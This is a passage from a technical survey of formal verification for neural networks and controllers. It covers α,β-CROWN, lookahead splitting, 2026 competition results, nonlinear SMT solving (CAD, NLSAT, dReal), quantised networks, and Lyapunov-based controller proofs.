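Over the allowed square, the smallest value of the right-hand side is −2 times the larger of the two α's. Setting both to 1 gives y ≥ −2, setting both to 1/2 gives y ≥ −1, and setting both to 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is the exact minimum. Deep networks have no such simple rule, because the best slope for one neuron depends on all the others. The program therefore adjusts all the α's together by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Every setting gives a valid bound (rounding errors aside), so stopping early may leave the bound looser but still valid.

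When the best bound is still too loose, α,β-CROWN splits on a ReLU and computes bounds for many cases at once on the GPU. Each case comes with extra conditions on the signs of the weighted sums, and these are where β comes in. Suppose both ReLUs in the example are active, so that y = 2·x1. Over the whole square, 2·x1 can be as low as −2. But x1 = −1 cannot occur in this case, because at least one of the two sums would then be negative. The program uses this by subtracting a multiple of each sum:

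y ≥ 2·x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2).

This is valid for any β's that are at least 0, because neither sum is negative in this case. With β1 = β2 = 1 the right-hand side is 0, so the bound improves from −2 to 0. The program tunes the α's and β's together by gradient ascent. For smaller networks it can also fall back on mixed-integer programming, the exact method with a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU.

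Like SMT solvers, specialised solvers split on ReLUs, use a relaxation to close cases, and can learn rules from the cases they close. Davis and Wu compare the rules learned by PICID and α,β-CROWN. Let r1 be 1 if the first ReLU is active and 0 if inactive, and define r2 the same way for the second. After closing the case where both are active, α,β-CROWN can add r1 + r2 ≤ 1. In general, it adds the r's of the active choices, subtracts the r's of the inactive ones, and requires the result to be at most the number of active choices minus 1. This inequality excludes the same combination as a conflict clause would, but it can also tighten bounds in cases where the solver has not yet split on those neurons.

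α,β-CROWN gives up the generality of SMT. It accepts networks and properties in the competition's format, where an SMT solver accepts any formula in its theory. It also does without the exact check that a list of linear constraints is contradictory, and without a step-by-step proof for another program to check. Its arithmetic is 32-bit or 64-bit floating point.

### Trying a split before making it

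Every solver described here must choose which ReLU to split on next, and a poor choice near the top of the tree doubles work that a better one would have avoided. Most heuristics use information the solver already has. In July 2026, Davis and colleagues tested a slower method called lookahead, which simulates several splits and measures their effects before choosing one.

In Marabou, their procedure shortlists ten ReLUs whose side is most in doubt. For each one it tries both sides, recomputes the bounds, splits once more on another ReLU and counts how many further ReLUs have become stable. If a split stabilises a ReLUs on one side and b on the other, its score is

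ab / (a + b + 1).

A split that stabilises five neurons on each side scores 2.3, while one that stabilises nine on one side and one on the other scores 0.8. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because a lopsided split leaves one case nearly as hard as the original problem. Lookahead is slow, so the solver uses it only for the top five levels and then returns to its usual heuristic.

The paper's headline figure of 57 per cent more queries solved comes from a single benchmark of 235 queries, on which one version of Marabou went from 30 solved to 47. On four sets of 500 digit-recognition queries, the change ranged from three fewer solved to eleven more. α,β-CROWN already simulated splits to a depth of one, so it had less to gain. With two-level lookahead, it solved two more queries across six benchmarks, and the proofs that required splitting ran 15 to 24 per cent faster on average.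 The extra computation helps mainly on hard queries. One easy query went from 0.2 seconds to 2.5, while a hard one dropped from 538 seconds to 66.

Davis and Wu use similar simulations to add clauses linking one ReLU's side to another's, which the original formula lacks. Before the search begins, their method fixes each unstable ReLU to each side in turn and computes quick bounds. If one side leads to a contradiction, the other side must hold throughout the search. If fixing one ReLU forces another to one side, the method records a rule such as "if h1 is active, then h7 is inactive". An ordinary SAT solver can then combine thousands of these rules very quickly and use them to shorten learned clauses.

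In the running example, this settles the property without any search. A counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 must have h1 active, because otherwise only h2 contributes to y, and h2 cannot exceed 2. By the same argument, h2 must be active too. But then y = 2·x1, which is also at most 2, so the property holds.

They added the method to a version of Marabou that already had PICID's clause learning, and to α,β-CROWN. The gains differ a good deal:

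| Solver and benchmark | Proved before | Proved after | Timeouts before | Timeouts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 | 40 | 15 |
| Marabou, digits | 102 | 137 | 122 | 85 |
| Marabou, sentence classifiers | 242 | 266 | 238 | 235 |
| α,β-CROWN, four image benchmarks | 405 | 414 | 88 | 79 |

On the sentence classifiers, Marabou also found fewer violations with the new rules (575, down from 596) because they changed the order in which it explored cases.

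α,β-CROWN had 88 timeouts to work on, and the added reasoning removed only nine. On one of its benchmarks the average number of cases fell from about 9,100 to 2,700, yet the average time for a proof fell only from 17.9 seconds to 16.1. A GPU handles so many cases at once that removing two-thirds of them saves little time. SAT-style reasoning seems to be worth most in a solver that spends a long time on each case, and that is the kind of solver that has fallen behind.

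### The 2026 competition

The competition gives the broadest comparison of these designs. Each team chooses among cloud machines of equal cost, with or without a GPU. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each query, and an answer within the limit earns full points however long it took. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100, which gives a benchmark with a thousand queries the same weight as one with twelve. The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. In 2026 it had 24, so the maximum score was 2,400.

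Thirteen tools took part. These are the top four, together with a deliberately simple one:

| Place | Tool | Main method | Score | Solved, of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation, splitting on GPU | 2344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Several bounding methods, splitting on GPU | 2278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | Geometric enclosures, splitting | 1813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | Clause learning over computed bounds | 1725.5 | 2,637 |
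| 9 | SuperSimple | Attack and bounds, no splitting | 665.3 | 1,551 |

Vibecheck is a new solver that two people at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It came within three per cent of the winner. SuperSimple, from RWTH Aachen University, runs an attack, computes bounds and stops if neither settles the query. It solved 46 per cent of the queries, including 149 of the 150 in a benchmark on malware detection. Nearly half of the competition's queries can therefore be solved without searching over cases, so a tool's total is an imperfect measure of how well it searches. The benchmark of networks trained for provable robustness is a better measure. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of its 60 queries and NeuralSAT solved 20, while SuperSimple found 11 violations and no proofs.

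NeuralSAT did better in 2025, when there were 16 regular benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues report that it came second with 1430.2 points and 2,437 queries solved, behind α,β-CROWN (1566.9 points, 2,575 queries) and ahead of PyRAT (1228.4 points, 2,092 queries). NeuralSAT's share of the maximum score then dropped from 89 per cent to 72. Both competition reports list the same version of its code, so the drop was probably due more to new benchmarks and stricter checking than to any change in the tool. On the sentence-classification benchmark it solved 963 of 1,080 queries but scored zero because of penalties for 86 wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Penalties also reduced its score to zero on another benchmark, and it solved nothing on two more.

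Even without the penalties, clause learning gave NeuralSAT no visible advantage. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN both solved all 100 logic puzzles in the SAT ReLU benchmark, which might be expected to suit a SAT-style method. On the Relusplitter networks, which have added unstable ReLUs, NeuralSAT solved 108 of the 120 queries and α,β-CROWN solved them all.

These comparisons are between whole tools, so they can't separate the value of clause learning from other differences, such as the years of GPU engineering a large team has put into α,β-CROWN. The experiments by Davis and Wu are better evidence on that point because they change one component and leave the rest of the solver alone. Marabou and PICID did not enter in 2026.

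### Network sizes and language models

The networks in the competition range from about 100 parameters, in the smallest SAT ReLU puzzles, to 138 million in VGG16, an image classifier from 2014. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 queries and NeuralSAT proved 15.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The competition also included two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties tested on them. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 hold, and nobody produced a counterexample. On traffic-sign networks with one or two million parameters, α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of 45 queries, and no tool proved any property.

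Current language models are far out of reach. DeepSeek-V3, an open model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many as VGG16, and larger models have followed. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, which is closer to the competition's range. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to check whether this model's predicted next word piece stays the same when the numbers representing the input text change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples. Its certificates are weaker than proofs by α,β-CROWN or an SMT solver, because the method estimates an error and then multiplies it by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5 it certified 54 per cent, but testing found unsound results. Increasing the factor to 2 removed those and gave the 40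 per cent figure.

Transformers, which include nearly all current language models, are hard to verify partly because of their size and partly because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. Linear real arithmetic cannot express such products, even for a small network.

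## What SMT tools can do with nonlinear real constraints

Besides the products inside a transformer, linear real arithmetic leaves out exponentials, sines and cosines. The smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh contain the exponential function e^x. So does softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Sines and cosines appear in the equations of motion of physical systems such as a pendulum or a turning car.

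Many classifiers end with a softmax, which never changes which score is highest. A robustness query can therefore avoid this nonlinearity by dropping the softmax and comparing the raw scores. The softmax inside a transformer's layers can't be dropped this way, because later steps use its exact values.

Splitting is also less effective for tanh than for ReLU. Once a solver has fixed a side for every ReLU, only a linear program remains. Tanh has no straight pieces, so it stays curved on every interval, however finely a solver divides its input range.

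### Which problems are decidable

A theory is decidable if some algorithm gives the right answer for every formula in finite time. The theories that networks need differ a great deal in this respect:

| Constraints | Where they arise | Is satisfiability decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (LRA) | ReLU networks | Yes, with one linear program per case |
| Polynomial (NRA) | Products in transformers | Yes, but complete methods can be extremely slow |
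| Polynomials and e^x | Sigmoid, tanh, softmax | Yes, if Schanuel's conjecture is true |
| Polynomials and sine, over an unlimited range | Physical systems | No |

Alfred Tarski published an algorithm for nonlinear real arithmetic (NRA) in 1948. The complete method that solvers use today, cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), dates from 1975. It can take doubly exponential time, meaning that the number of steps can grow like 2^(2^n) for n variables, which is about 4 billion for five variables and 18 quintillion for six. Algorithms with a better worst case exist for plain satisfiability, but they have not been competitive in practice.

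Sine makes satisfiability undecidable because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer. A formula with sines can therefore force its variables to be integers, and no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has an integer solution. This argument applies only when the variables are unbounded. If each variable must lie between −10 and 10, it has only 21 possible integer values, and a program could try every combination.

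Tarski also asked whether the theory stays decidable when e^x is added. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that it does if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. In 2023 Omri Isac, Yoni Zohar, Clark Barrett and Guy Katz proved that verification is decidable for networks with certain sigmoid-like activations exactly when the theory with e^x is decidable. Proving that a verifier can settle every query about such networks would therefore also settle Tarski's question, though individual queries can still be easy.

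### Cutting space into cells

A small change to the running example makes it nonlinear. Suppose the network multiplies its two hidden neurons instead of adding them, so that y = h1·h2, and the designer again wants y ≤ 1.5. If either ReLU is inactive, y is 0. If both are active, then

y = (x1 + x2)(x1 − x2) = x1² − x2²,

and a violation needs x1² − x2² > 1.5.

CAD divides space into cells in which no polynomial changes sign, so testing one point in each cell is enough. The curve x1² − x2² = 1.5 has two branches, one opening to the right from x1 = √1.5 (about 1.22) and the other opening to the left from x1 = −√1.5. CAD cuts the x1 axis at these two values, then divides the resulting vertical strips and the two cut lines wherever the curve meets them. The two outer strips have five cells each, the middle strip has one, and the two cut lines have three each, which makes 17. The limits on the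 inputs add more polynomials and more cuts. With more variables, each round of cutting produces a larger set of polynomials of higher degree for the next round, which causes the doubly exponential growth.

NLSAT, the main algorithm for polynomials in the solver Z3, usually avoids building all the cells by assigning numbers to the variables one at a time and using CAD only to explain failures. In the example, it might try x1 = 0. Then x2² would have to be less than −1.5, which is impossible. CAD shows that the same contradiction arises for every x1 strictly between −√1.5 and √1.5, so NLSAT learns a clause that excludes the whole interval. Every allowed value of x1 lies in that interval, so the solver returns UNSAT after one failed guess.

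NLSAT can still do unnecessary work when a clause contains alternatives. *clauseSMT* (Wang, 2024) gives an example in which one clause allows y to lie in [−4, −2] or [2, 4], and another allows [−6, −5] or [1, 5]. If the solver chooses the first interval in each clause, it reaches a conflict, although any value from 2 to 4 satisfies both clauses. Wang's solver computes all the values each clause allows and intersects these sets before choosing particular alternatives. It solved more of the satisfiable formulas in SMT-LIB's polynomial collection than Z3, cvc5 or Yices2 did.

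### Adding straight lines as needed

Incremental linearisation relies mainly on a solver for linear real arithmetic (LRA). It replaces each product with a new variable that can at first take any value, and adds linear facts about the product only when the solver's answer violates them. Pulina and Tacchella applied much the same idea to the sigmoid, using shrinking boxes.

In the example, let a stand for x1² and b for x2². The query becomes a − b > 1.5, and the LRA solver might return x1 = x2 = 0, a = 2 and b = 0. Since 0² is not 2, the procedure excludes this answer by adding the fact that a is at most 1 when x1 lies between −1 and 1. (Between any two points on the graph of x², the curve lies below the straight line joining them, and the line joining the points at −1 and 1 is flat, at height 1.) The solver might next return a = 1 and b = −1, so the procedure adds b ≥ 0. Now a − b cannot exceed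 1, and the LRA solver returns UNSAT.

This proves the property, because every added fact is true of the real squares. Finding violations can be harder. For example, x² = 2 has only irrational solutions, but an LRA solver proposes only rational numbers, so the procedure would keep adding lines forever without another way to confirm that a solution exists. MathSAT and cvc5 both use incremental linearisation and extend it to exponentials and sines.

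### Interval solving and delta-satisfiability

The solver dReal works with ranges instead of exact algebra, which lets it treat tanh and sine much like any other function. Suppose the two neurons of the original network use tanh instead of ReLU:

y = tanh(x1 + x2) + tanh(x1 − x2).

The largest value of y is 2·tanh(1), about 1.523, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. To prove that y never exceeds 1.6, the solver assumes y > 1.6 and narrows the ranges until one of them is empty. As before, z1 and z2 stand for the two sums and h1 and h2 for the neurons' outputs:

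```
z1 ≤ 2          so   h1 ≤ 0.964
y > 1.6         so   h2 > 0.636   and   z2 > 0.751
x2 = x1 - z2    so   x2 < 0.249
z1 = x1 + x2    so   z1 < 1.249   and   h1 < 0.848
```

By symmetry, h2 is below 0.848 too. A second round with these tighter limits brings both neurons below 0.771, so y is below 1.542. This contradicts y > 1.6, which proves the property. When narrowing stalls, dReal splits the box of possible values in two and continues with each half.

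Interval methods have trouble when a property only just holds. No finite amount of splitting may separate the true maximum from the limit, and rounding makes exact comparisons impossible anyway. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke dealt with this in 2012 by changing the question. Write every inequality as f(x) > 0 or f(x) ≥ 0, with all variables in a bounded box, and choose a small positive number δ. The weakened formula replaces each 0 by −δ. (An equation f(x) = 0 becomes |f(x)| ≤ δ.) The solver then returns one of two answers:

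- **UNSAT:** the original formula has no solution.
- **δ-SAT:** the weakened formula has a solution.

An algorithm can always give one of these answers, even with sines and exponentials, because the ranges become accurate to within δ once the boxes are small enough. But it may need a very large number of boxes. Cutting each input's range from −1 to 1 into pieces of width 0.01 gives 40,000 boxes for two inputs and about 10^23 for ten.

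An UNSAT answer proves the property, just as it would from an ordinary solver, but a δ-SAT answer does not show that the property fails. For example, the tanh network satisfies the limit y ≤ 1.53 by a small margin. With δ = 0.01, the weakened query is y > 1.52, which the point (1, 0) satisfies, so the solver may return δ-SAT although no violation exists. With δ = 0.001, the weakened query is y > 1.529, which is above the network's maximum, so the solver has to return UNSAT. For the exact limit, y ≤ 2·tanh(1), no δ is small enough to guarantee a proof.

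A user can check a δ-SAT answer by running the network on the reported inputs. If the output stays within its limit, rerunning the solver with a smaller δ may give a definite answer, but usually takes longer. In a deep network, if the query has a separate variable for every neuron, each neuron's equation gets its own slack of δ, and later layers can magnify the combined error. Control engineers still find dReal useful, for instance to check Lyapunov conditions, which guarantee that a controlled system settles down.

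### How current solvers compare

SMT-COMP, the annual competition for general SMT solvers, allows 20 minutes per formula. Its linear category is QF_LRA and its polynomial category is QF_NRA, where QF means "quantifier-free". According to SMT-COMP's *QF_LRA (Single Query Track)* (2024), OpenSMT solved 574 of 595 linear formulas (96 per cent). The polynomial winner was Z3-alpha, a version of Z3 with automatically generated strategies. It solved 2,813 of 3,104 formulas (91 per cent), according to SMT-COMP's *QF_NRA (Single Query Track)* (2024). Z3-alpha found more satisfying solutions than cvc5 (1,418 against 1,360), but cvc5 gave more UNSAT answers (1,428 against 1,395), which are the ones that prove properties.

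The gap between linear and polynomial formulas was wider in 2025 on a track that requires solvers to produce solutions that a separate program can check. SMT-COMP's *QF_LRA (Model Validation Track)* (2025) records that OpenSMT did this for 483 of 497 linear formulas. For polynomial formulas, SMT-COMP (2025) lists SMT-RAT as the winner with 2,090 of 2,777, ahead of cvc5 with 2,017. Yices2 gave 2,105 correct answers but lost because it had an error score of 435.

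Only 161 of SMT-RAT's 687 failures were timeouts. The others may have come more from difficulty writing down solutions than from difficulty finding them, since a polynomial's solution can be an irrational number, which no finite decimal expresses exactly. SMT-RAT solved 2,024 formulas in the first 24 seconds and only 66 more in the rest of the 20-minute limit.

Linear formulas can also be very hard to solve. The parallel track of SMT-COMP (2025) had 38 of them, and the winner, SMTS, solved 21 using the computing time of more than a hundred processors.

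Overall scores hide large differences between families of problems. Wang (2024), in *DNLSAT*, ran slightly older versions of three solvers on all 12,134 polynomial formulas in the SMT-LIB collection. These are the totals for the whole collection and for four of its families:

| Family | Formulas | Z3 | Yices2 | cvc5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meti-tarski (proofs of inequalities) | 7,006 | 6,996 | 6,957 | 6,924 |
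| LassoRanker (program termination) | 821 | 318 | 382 | 775 |
| Sturm-MBO (biology) | 405 | 124 | 285 | 285 |
| kissing (points on a sphere) | 45 | 33 | 10 | 17 |
| Whole collection | 12,134 | 10,948 | 10,984 | 11,284 |

More than half of the collection comes from one family that every solver solves easily. On the other families the ranking of solvers changes completely, with cvc5 far ahead on program termination and Z3 far ahead on the sphere problems. None of the families consists of neural networks, so a good score is only indirect evidence that a solver could handle a transformer.

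The choice of solver also depends on the functions in the query. Z3, Yices2 and SMT-RAT mainly handle polynomials, while cvc5, MathSAT and dReal also accept exponentials and sines. MathSAT and dReal are not among the leaders above, and dReal would be hard to compare with them anyway, because δ-SAT does not count as a solution in the ordinary sense.

### Gradient search on GPUs

Several recent solvers turn each constraint into a penalty that shrinks as the constraint comes closer to being true, then search for a solution by minimising the penalties with gradient descent. For the product network and the forbidden output y > 0.9, the penalty when both ReLUs are active is 0.9 − (x1² − x2²). At (0.5, 0.2) the penalty is 0.69, and gradient descent raises x1 and lowers x2. The search moves towards (1, 0), where y = 1, and finds a violation on the way.

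*Using GPUs and LLMs Can Be Satisfying for Nonlinear Real Arithmetic Problems* (Brix, Walczak and colleagues, 2026) presents GANRA, which applies this idea to polynomials on a GPU. GANRA starts its search from 10,000 random points at once and groups similar operations so the GPU can run them together. An equation is hard to satisfy exactly by small steps, so GANRA accepts a candidate within 0.0001 and then uses Z3 to look for an exact solution nearby. In one version, OpenAI's language model o1-preview wrote the code that evaluates the formulas. Mistakes in this code could make GANRA miss solutions but could not make it report false ones, because GANRA checks every candidate.

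They compared GANRA with two general solvers and with two earlier tools that use gradients, ugotNL and NRAgo. The test problems were the sphere family and the 120 Sturm-MBO formulas not known to be unsatisfiable, with ten minutes for each:

| Tool | Sphere problems solved, of 45 | Sturm-MBO solved, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 34 | 1 |
| cvc5 | 16 | 0 |
| ugotNL | 27 | 10 |
| NRAgo | 39 | 6 |
| GANRA, hand-written code | 40 | 57 |
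| GANRA, code from the language model | 40 | 38 |

The Sturm-MBO column slightly overstates GANRA's performance, because GANRA worked on an easier version of the problem. Each formula requires a point where a long polynomial equals zero. GANRA instead searched for one point where the polynomial is positive and another where it is negative. Finding both proves that a zero lies between them without locating it. But the other tools did no better on this version than on the original, with ugotNL dropping from 10 to 9 and NRAgo from 6 to 2.

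GANRA can never return UNSAT. If its search finds nothing, the formula may have no solution, or it may have one that the search missed from all 10,000 starting points. The complete Sturm-MBO family has another 285 formulas, and in Wang's tests cvc5 and Yices2 each proved 285 formulas in the family UNSAT. GANRA would have run until its time limit on each of those.

*Continuous Optimization for Satisfiability Modulo Theories on Linear Real Arithmetic* (Cen, Ebler and Fong, 2026) has the same limitation. Its solver, FourierSMT, uses gradients to search for solutions to formulas that mix true-or-false variables with linear inequalities. An inequality such as y > 1.5 is either true or false, so it has no gradient to follow. FourierSMT creates one by adding random noise to y and computing the probability that the inequality holds. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, this probability is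 16 per cent at y = 1, 50 per cent at y = 1.5 and 84 per cent at y = 2. A lot of noise smooths out misleading local optima but slows the search, so the solver starts with a lot and gradually reduces it.

Cen and colleagues prove that a formula is satisfiable exactly when the minimum of their unsmoothed function equals a known number, so proving that the function never gets that low would establish UNSAT. Gradient descent cannot prove this because it may stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest, so FourierSMT returns only SAT or "unknown". In tests on large scheduling and placement tasks, with up to 10,000 variables or 700,000 constraints, it ran up to eight times as fast as leading SMT solvers. In network verification, a faster search of this kind could find more violations, which is what the gradient attack in α,β-CROWN is already used for, but it could not replace the part of a verifier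 that proves properties.

### Turning formulas into networks

Network verifiers use bound propagation, a GPU method that can return UNSAT. Lu (2025), in *Neural network based method for solving SMT problems*, applies it to general formulas by reversing the usual translation from networks to formulas. The method reads an NRA formula in SMT-LIB format, builds a network that computes its constraints, and writes a VNN-LIB query for α,β-CROWN.

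For example, a network could encode the constraint x1² − x2² > 1.5 by taking x1 and x2 as inputs, squaring each, and outputting x1² − x2² − 1.5. To test the constraint, α,β-CROWN would enclose the squares between straight lines and split the input box where the lines are too far from the curve. If its bounds show that the output is never positive, the constraint is UNSAT for inputs in that box.

Lu demonstrates the method on illustrative cases, so it is unclear how it would compare with cvc5 or Z3 on a large collection of formulas. It looks poorly suited to NRA formulas whose variables range over all real numbers, because bound propagation needs a finite box to start from, and to formulas with equations, because a numerical search rarely lands exactly on zero. The earlier caution about rounding errors in verifiers also applies here.

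### Quantised networks and VNN-LIB 2.0

A quantised network stores its weights as small whole numbers, often of 8 bits, to save memory and energy. Real arithmetic, linear or not, is the wrong theory for such a network because the network's behaviour depends on rounding and on what happens when a number is too large for the available bits.

SMT solvers can represent this exactly with the theory of bit-vectors, in which each variable is a fixed-length string of bits. Suppose a chip runs the original two-neuron network in steps of 0.25, so that the whole number 4 stands for an input of 1. At x1 = x2 = 1 the first sum is 4 + 4 = 8. A signed 4-bit number can only hold values from −8 to 7, and on simple hardware the sum wraps round to −8. The ReLU then outputs 0, where the real-valued network outputs 2. A bit-vector query would reveal this error, and an LRA query would not. (Practical designs usually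 add numbers in wider registers and clip the result, and the encoding has to describe those steps too.)

Every bit-vector formula is decidable, because its variables have finitely many values. The usual method translates the arithmetic into a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates for a SAT solver. These circuits grow quickly. Multiplying two 8-bit variables takes 64 one-bit products and then a series of additions, and a network has thousands of multiplications, though constant weights allow some simplification. Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved in 2021 that exact verification of quantised networks against bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe it is harder. They also found encodings that made verification up to a thousand times as fast as earlier encodings did.

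A query therefore needs to specify which arithmetic it refers to. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, which Roy and colleagues describe, lets the user declare the number type of each input and output, such as real numbers, 32-bit floating point or 8-bit integers. It also lets a single query refer to several networks and to values inside hidden layers. For instance, a user could ask whether a quantised network's output ever differs from the original's by more than 0.1 on the same input.

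## Controllers in a feedback loop

A network can also control a physical system. Its input is the system's state, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and its output is an action, such as braking. The action changes the state, and a fraction of a second later the network computes another action from the new state. A classifier's output for one image doesn't affect the next image, so each output can be verified separately. With a controller, an action that looks harmless by itself may lead to a crash many steps later.

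A query about a controller therefore has to describe the physics as well as the network. The physics often involves sines and cosines, which dReal accepts but LRA solvers do not. The property is also more demanding because it covers all future time. For example, a car should keep its distance for the whole journey, however long that is.

A one-dimensional example shows what a proof has to deal with. Suppose x measures how far a machine has drifted from its target, and without control the drift grows by half at every step. A controller with two ReLUs pushes back with force u, and x′ is the state one step later:

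u = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1

x′ = 1.5x − u

The force u equals x when x lies between −1 and 1. Outside that range it stays at 1 or −1, because the motor has limited strength. From x = 1, the drift halves at every step. At x = 2, the force just cancels the growth, so the machine stays there, and from any point beyond 2 it drifts further away. The controller therefore brings the machine back to its target exactly when x starts strictly between −2 and 2.

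### Unrolling the loop

The most direct method is to copy the network and the physics once for each time step and feed the output of each copy into the next. Ten steps of the example need 20 ReLUs. The result is an ordinary query, and if the solver returns SAT, it also gives a starting state from which the system fails.

Unrolled queries grow quickly. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruise controller with 100 neurons that acts every 0.1 seconds. Checking it for 5 seconds takes 50 copies of the network, or 5,000 neurons. Another controller in the report, which balances a pole on a cart, acts every 0.02 seconds and has to work for 10 seconds, so checking it would take 500 copies.

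A proof for a fixed number of steps also does not cover later steps. If the example starts at x = 2.01, its distance from 2 grows by half at every step. After ten steps x is only about 2.58, so a ten-step check of the limit x ≤ 3 succeeds, even though x exceeds the limit at step 12.

### Enclosing the reachable states

A reachability tool works one step at a time instead of building one large query. It computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then uses that set as the starting point for the next step, and so on. If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for that many steps.

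However, each set includes some states the system cannot reach, and these errors build up. Suppose x starts between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts 1.5x between −1.5 and 1.5 and u between −1 and 1, so it puts x′ between −2.5 and 2.5. The true range is −0.5 to 0.5, because u is large exactly when x is large, but interval arithmetic treats x and u as independent. From the second step on, it also treats the two ReLUs as independent, so its range for u grows beyond the motor's limit of 1. After three steps, the computed range for x is −15.625 to 15.625, while the true range is −0.125 to 0.125.

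Better tools keep some of the connection between the state and the controller's output. CROWN-Reach, for example, bounds the output by linear functions of the state, using the method behind α,β-CROWN. It combines these bounds with Taylor models (polynomials with an error interval) of the physics. Tools can also split the starting set into small boxes and follow each one separately.

ARCH-COMP is a friendly annual competition for tools that verify control systems, and most of its entrants in the neural network category work this way. In 2026 four tools attempted 12 tasks. The tasks were the same as in 2025, when Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, recorded five tools. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons. These are some of the 2026 results for three of the tools:

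| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Undecided | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Quadrotor drone reaches and holds a height | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Undecided |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, standard training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Undecided |
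| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 7.6 s |
| Pole on a cart | Proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | Undecided | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | Undecided | No result | Undecided |

At least one tool settled each of the other tasks, sometimes by finding a violation. The tools simplified an aircraft collision-avoidance task by fixing how the pilot responds to advice. Sasaki and colleagues report that the outcomes were essentially the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach had become faster. Its proof for the double pendulum took 40 minutes in 2025 and 14 in 2026.

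The docking task has simple physics and a small controller, but nobody has solved it. The spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target through a square root, and according to the report, this nonlinear limit makes the task difficult. In the attempt with CORA, simulated flights looked stable, but the computed set of reachable states grew very rapidly.

Training the robot's controller on sets of possible states instead of single points made it faster to verify. CORA verified this robust version about 180 times as fast as the standard version.

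The fourth tool, immrax, solved a slightly different problem because it models the controller as reacting continuously, whereas the tasks specify one that updates its action at fixed intervals. On a single pendulum, immrax found a violation and the other three tools proved the property. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems.

### Lyapunov conditions

Every proof in the table covers a fixed period of at most 10 seconds. With a Lyapunov function, a proof can cover all future time by checking a single step. The idea, from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is to find a quantity that keeps falling until the system comes to rest, like the energy of a pendulum with friction.

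Let the target be the state 0, let B be a box of states around it, and let V be a continuous function that assigns a number to each state. For some level c, the conditions are:

1. V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other state x in B.
2. V(x′) < V(x) for every state x in B, other than 0, with V(x) ≤ c.
3. x′ is in B for every state x in B with V(x) ≤ c.

If the physics and the controller are continuous functions too, every path that starts in B with V(x) ≤ c stays there and approaches the target. (When time is continuous, condition 2 instead requires V to have a negative rate of change.)

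To check conditions 2 and 3, the user asks for a state that breaks one of them. The query contains one copy of the controller π and the physics f:

```
States to check:     x in B   and   c1 ≤ V(x) ≤ c2
Controller:          u = π(x)
Next state:          x' = f(x, u)
Forbidden outcomes:  V(x') ≥ V(x)   or   x' outside B
```

The lower limit c1 has to be above zero, because V(x′) and V(x) are both 0 at the target and the solver would otherwise always return SAT. UNSAT proves that V falls throughout the ring between c1 and c2. The user needs a separate argument for the small region inside the ring.

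For the one-dimensional example, V(x) = |x| works, and a network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With c1 = 0.1 and c2 = 1.9, the query is UNSAT. Each step within the ring lowers |x| by at least 0.05, so the machine comes within 0.1 of its target after at most 36 steps. With c2 = 2.1, the query is SAT, and x = 2 is one violation.

### Millions of boxes for a tiny network

LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark in the network verification competition, consists of queries of this kind. Kaulen and colleagues describe a controller for a simplified quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. The network has 275 parameters and six inputs. Another small ReLU network, trained to approximate the drone's physics, replaces the sines and cosines, so a proof applies only to the approximation. Each query concerns a randomly chosen ring c1 < V(x) < c2. In 2026 there were 80 queries, and their time limits totalled 0.6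 hours according to Ladner and colleagues, an average of about 27 seconds each.

*Clip-and-Verify* measured the work involved on an older version of the benchmark, called lsnc, which also tests Lyapunov conditions. *Clip-and-Verify* adds a technique called clipping to α,β-CROWN, which on these queries splits the ranges of the inputs instead of splitting on ReLUs. All the versions below proved the same 40 queries:

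| Version | Subproblems | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142,293,985 | 115 s |
| Relaxed clipping | 92,402,227 | 99 s |
| Relaxed clipping after each split | 66,412,652 | 98 s |
| Complete clipping | 5,334,421 | 84 s |

Without clipping, an average query required about 3.6 million subproblems. Clipping reduces this number by discarding the part of a box that a bound has already proved safe. In the earlier two-input network, for example, the bound y ≤ x1 + 2 proves y ≤ 2.5 wherever x1 ≤ 0.5, which covers three-quarters of the square, so only the remaining quarter needs more work.

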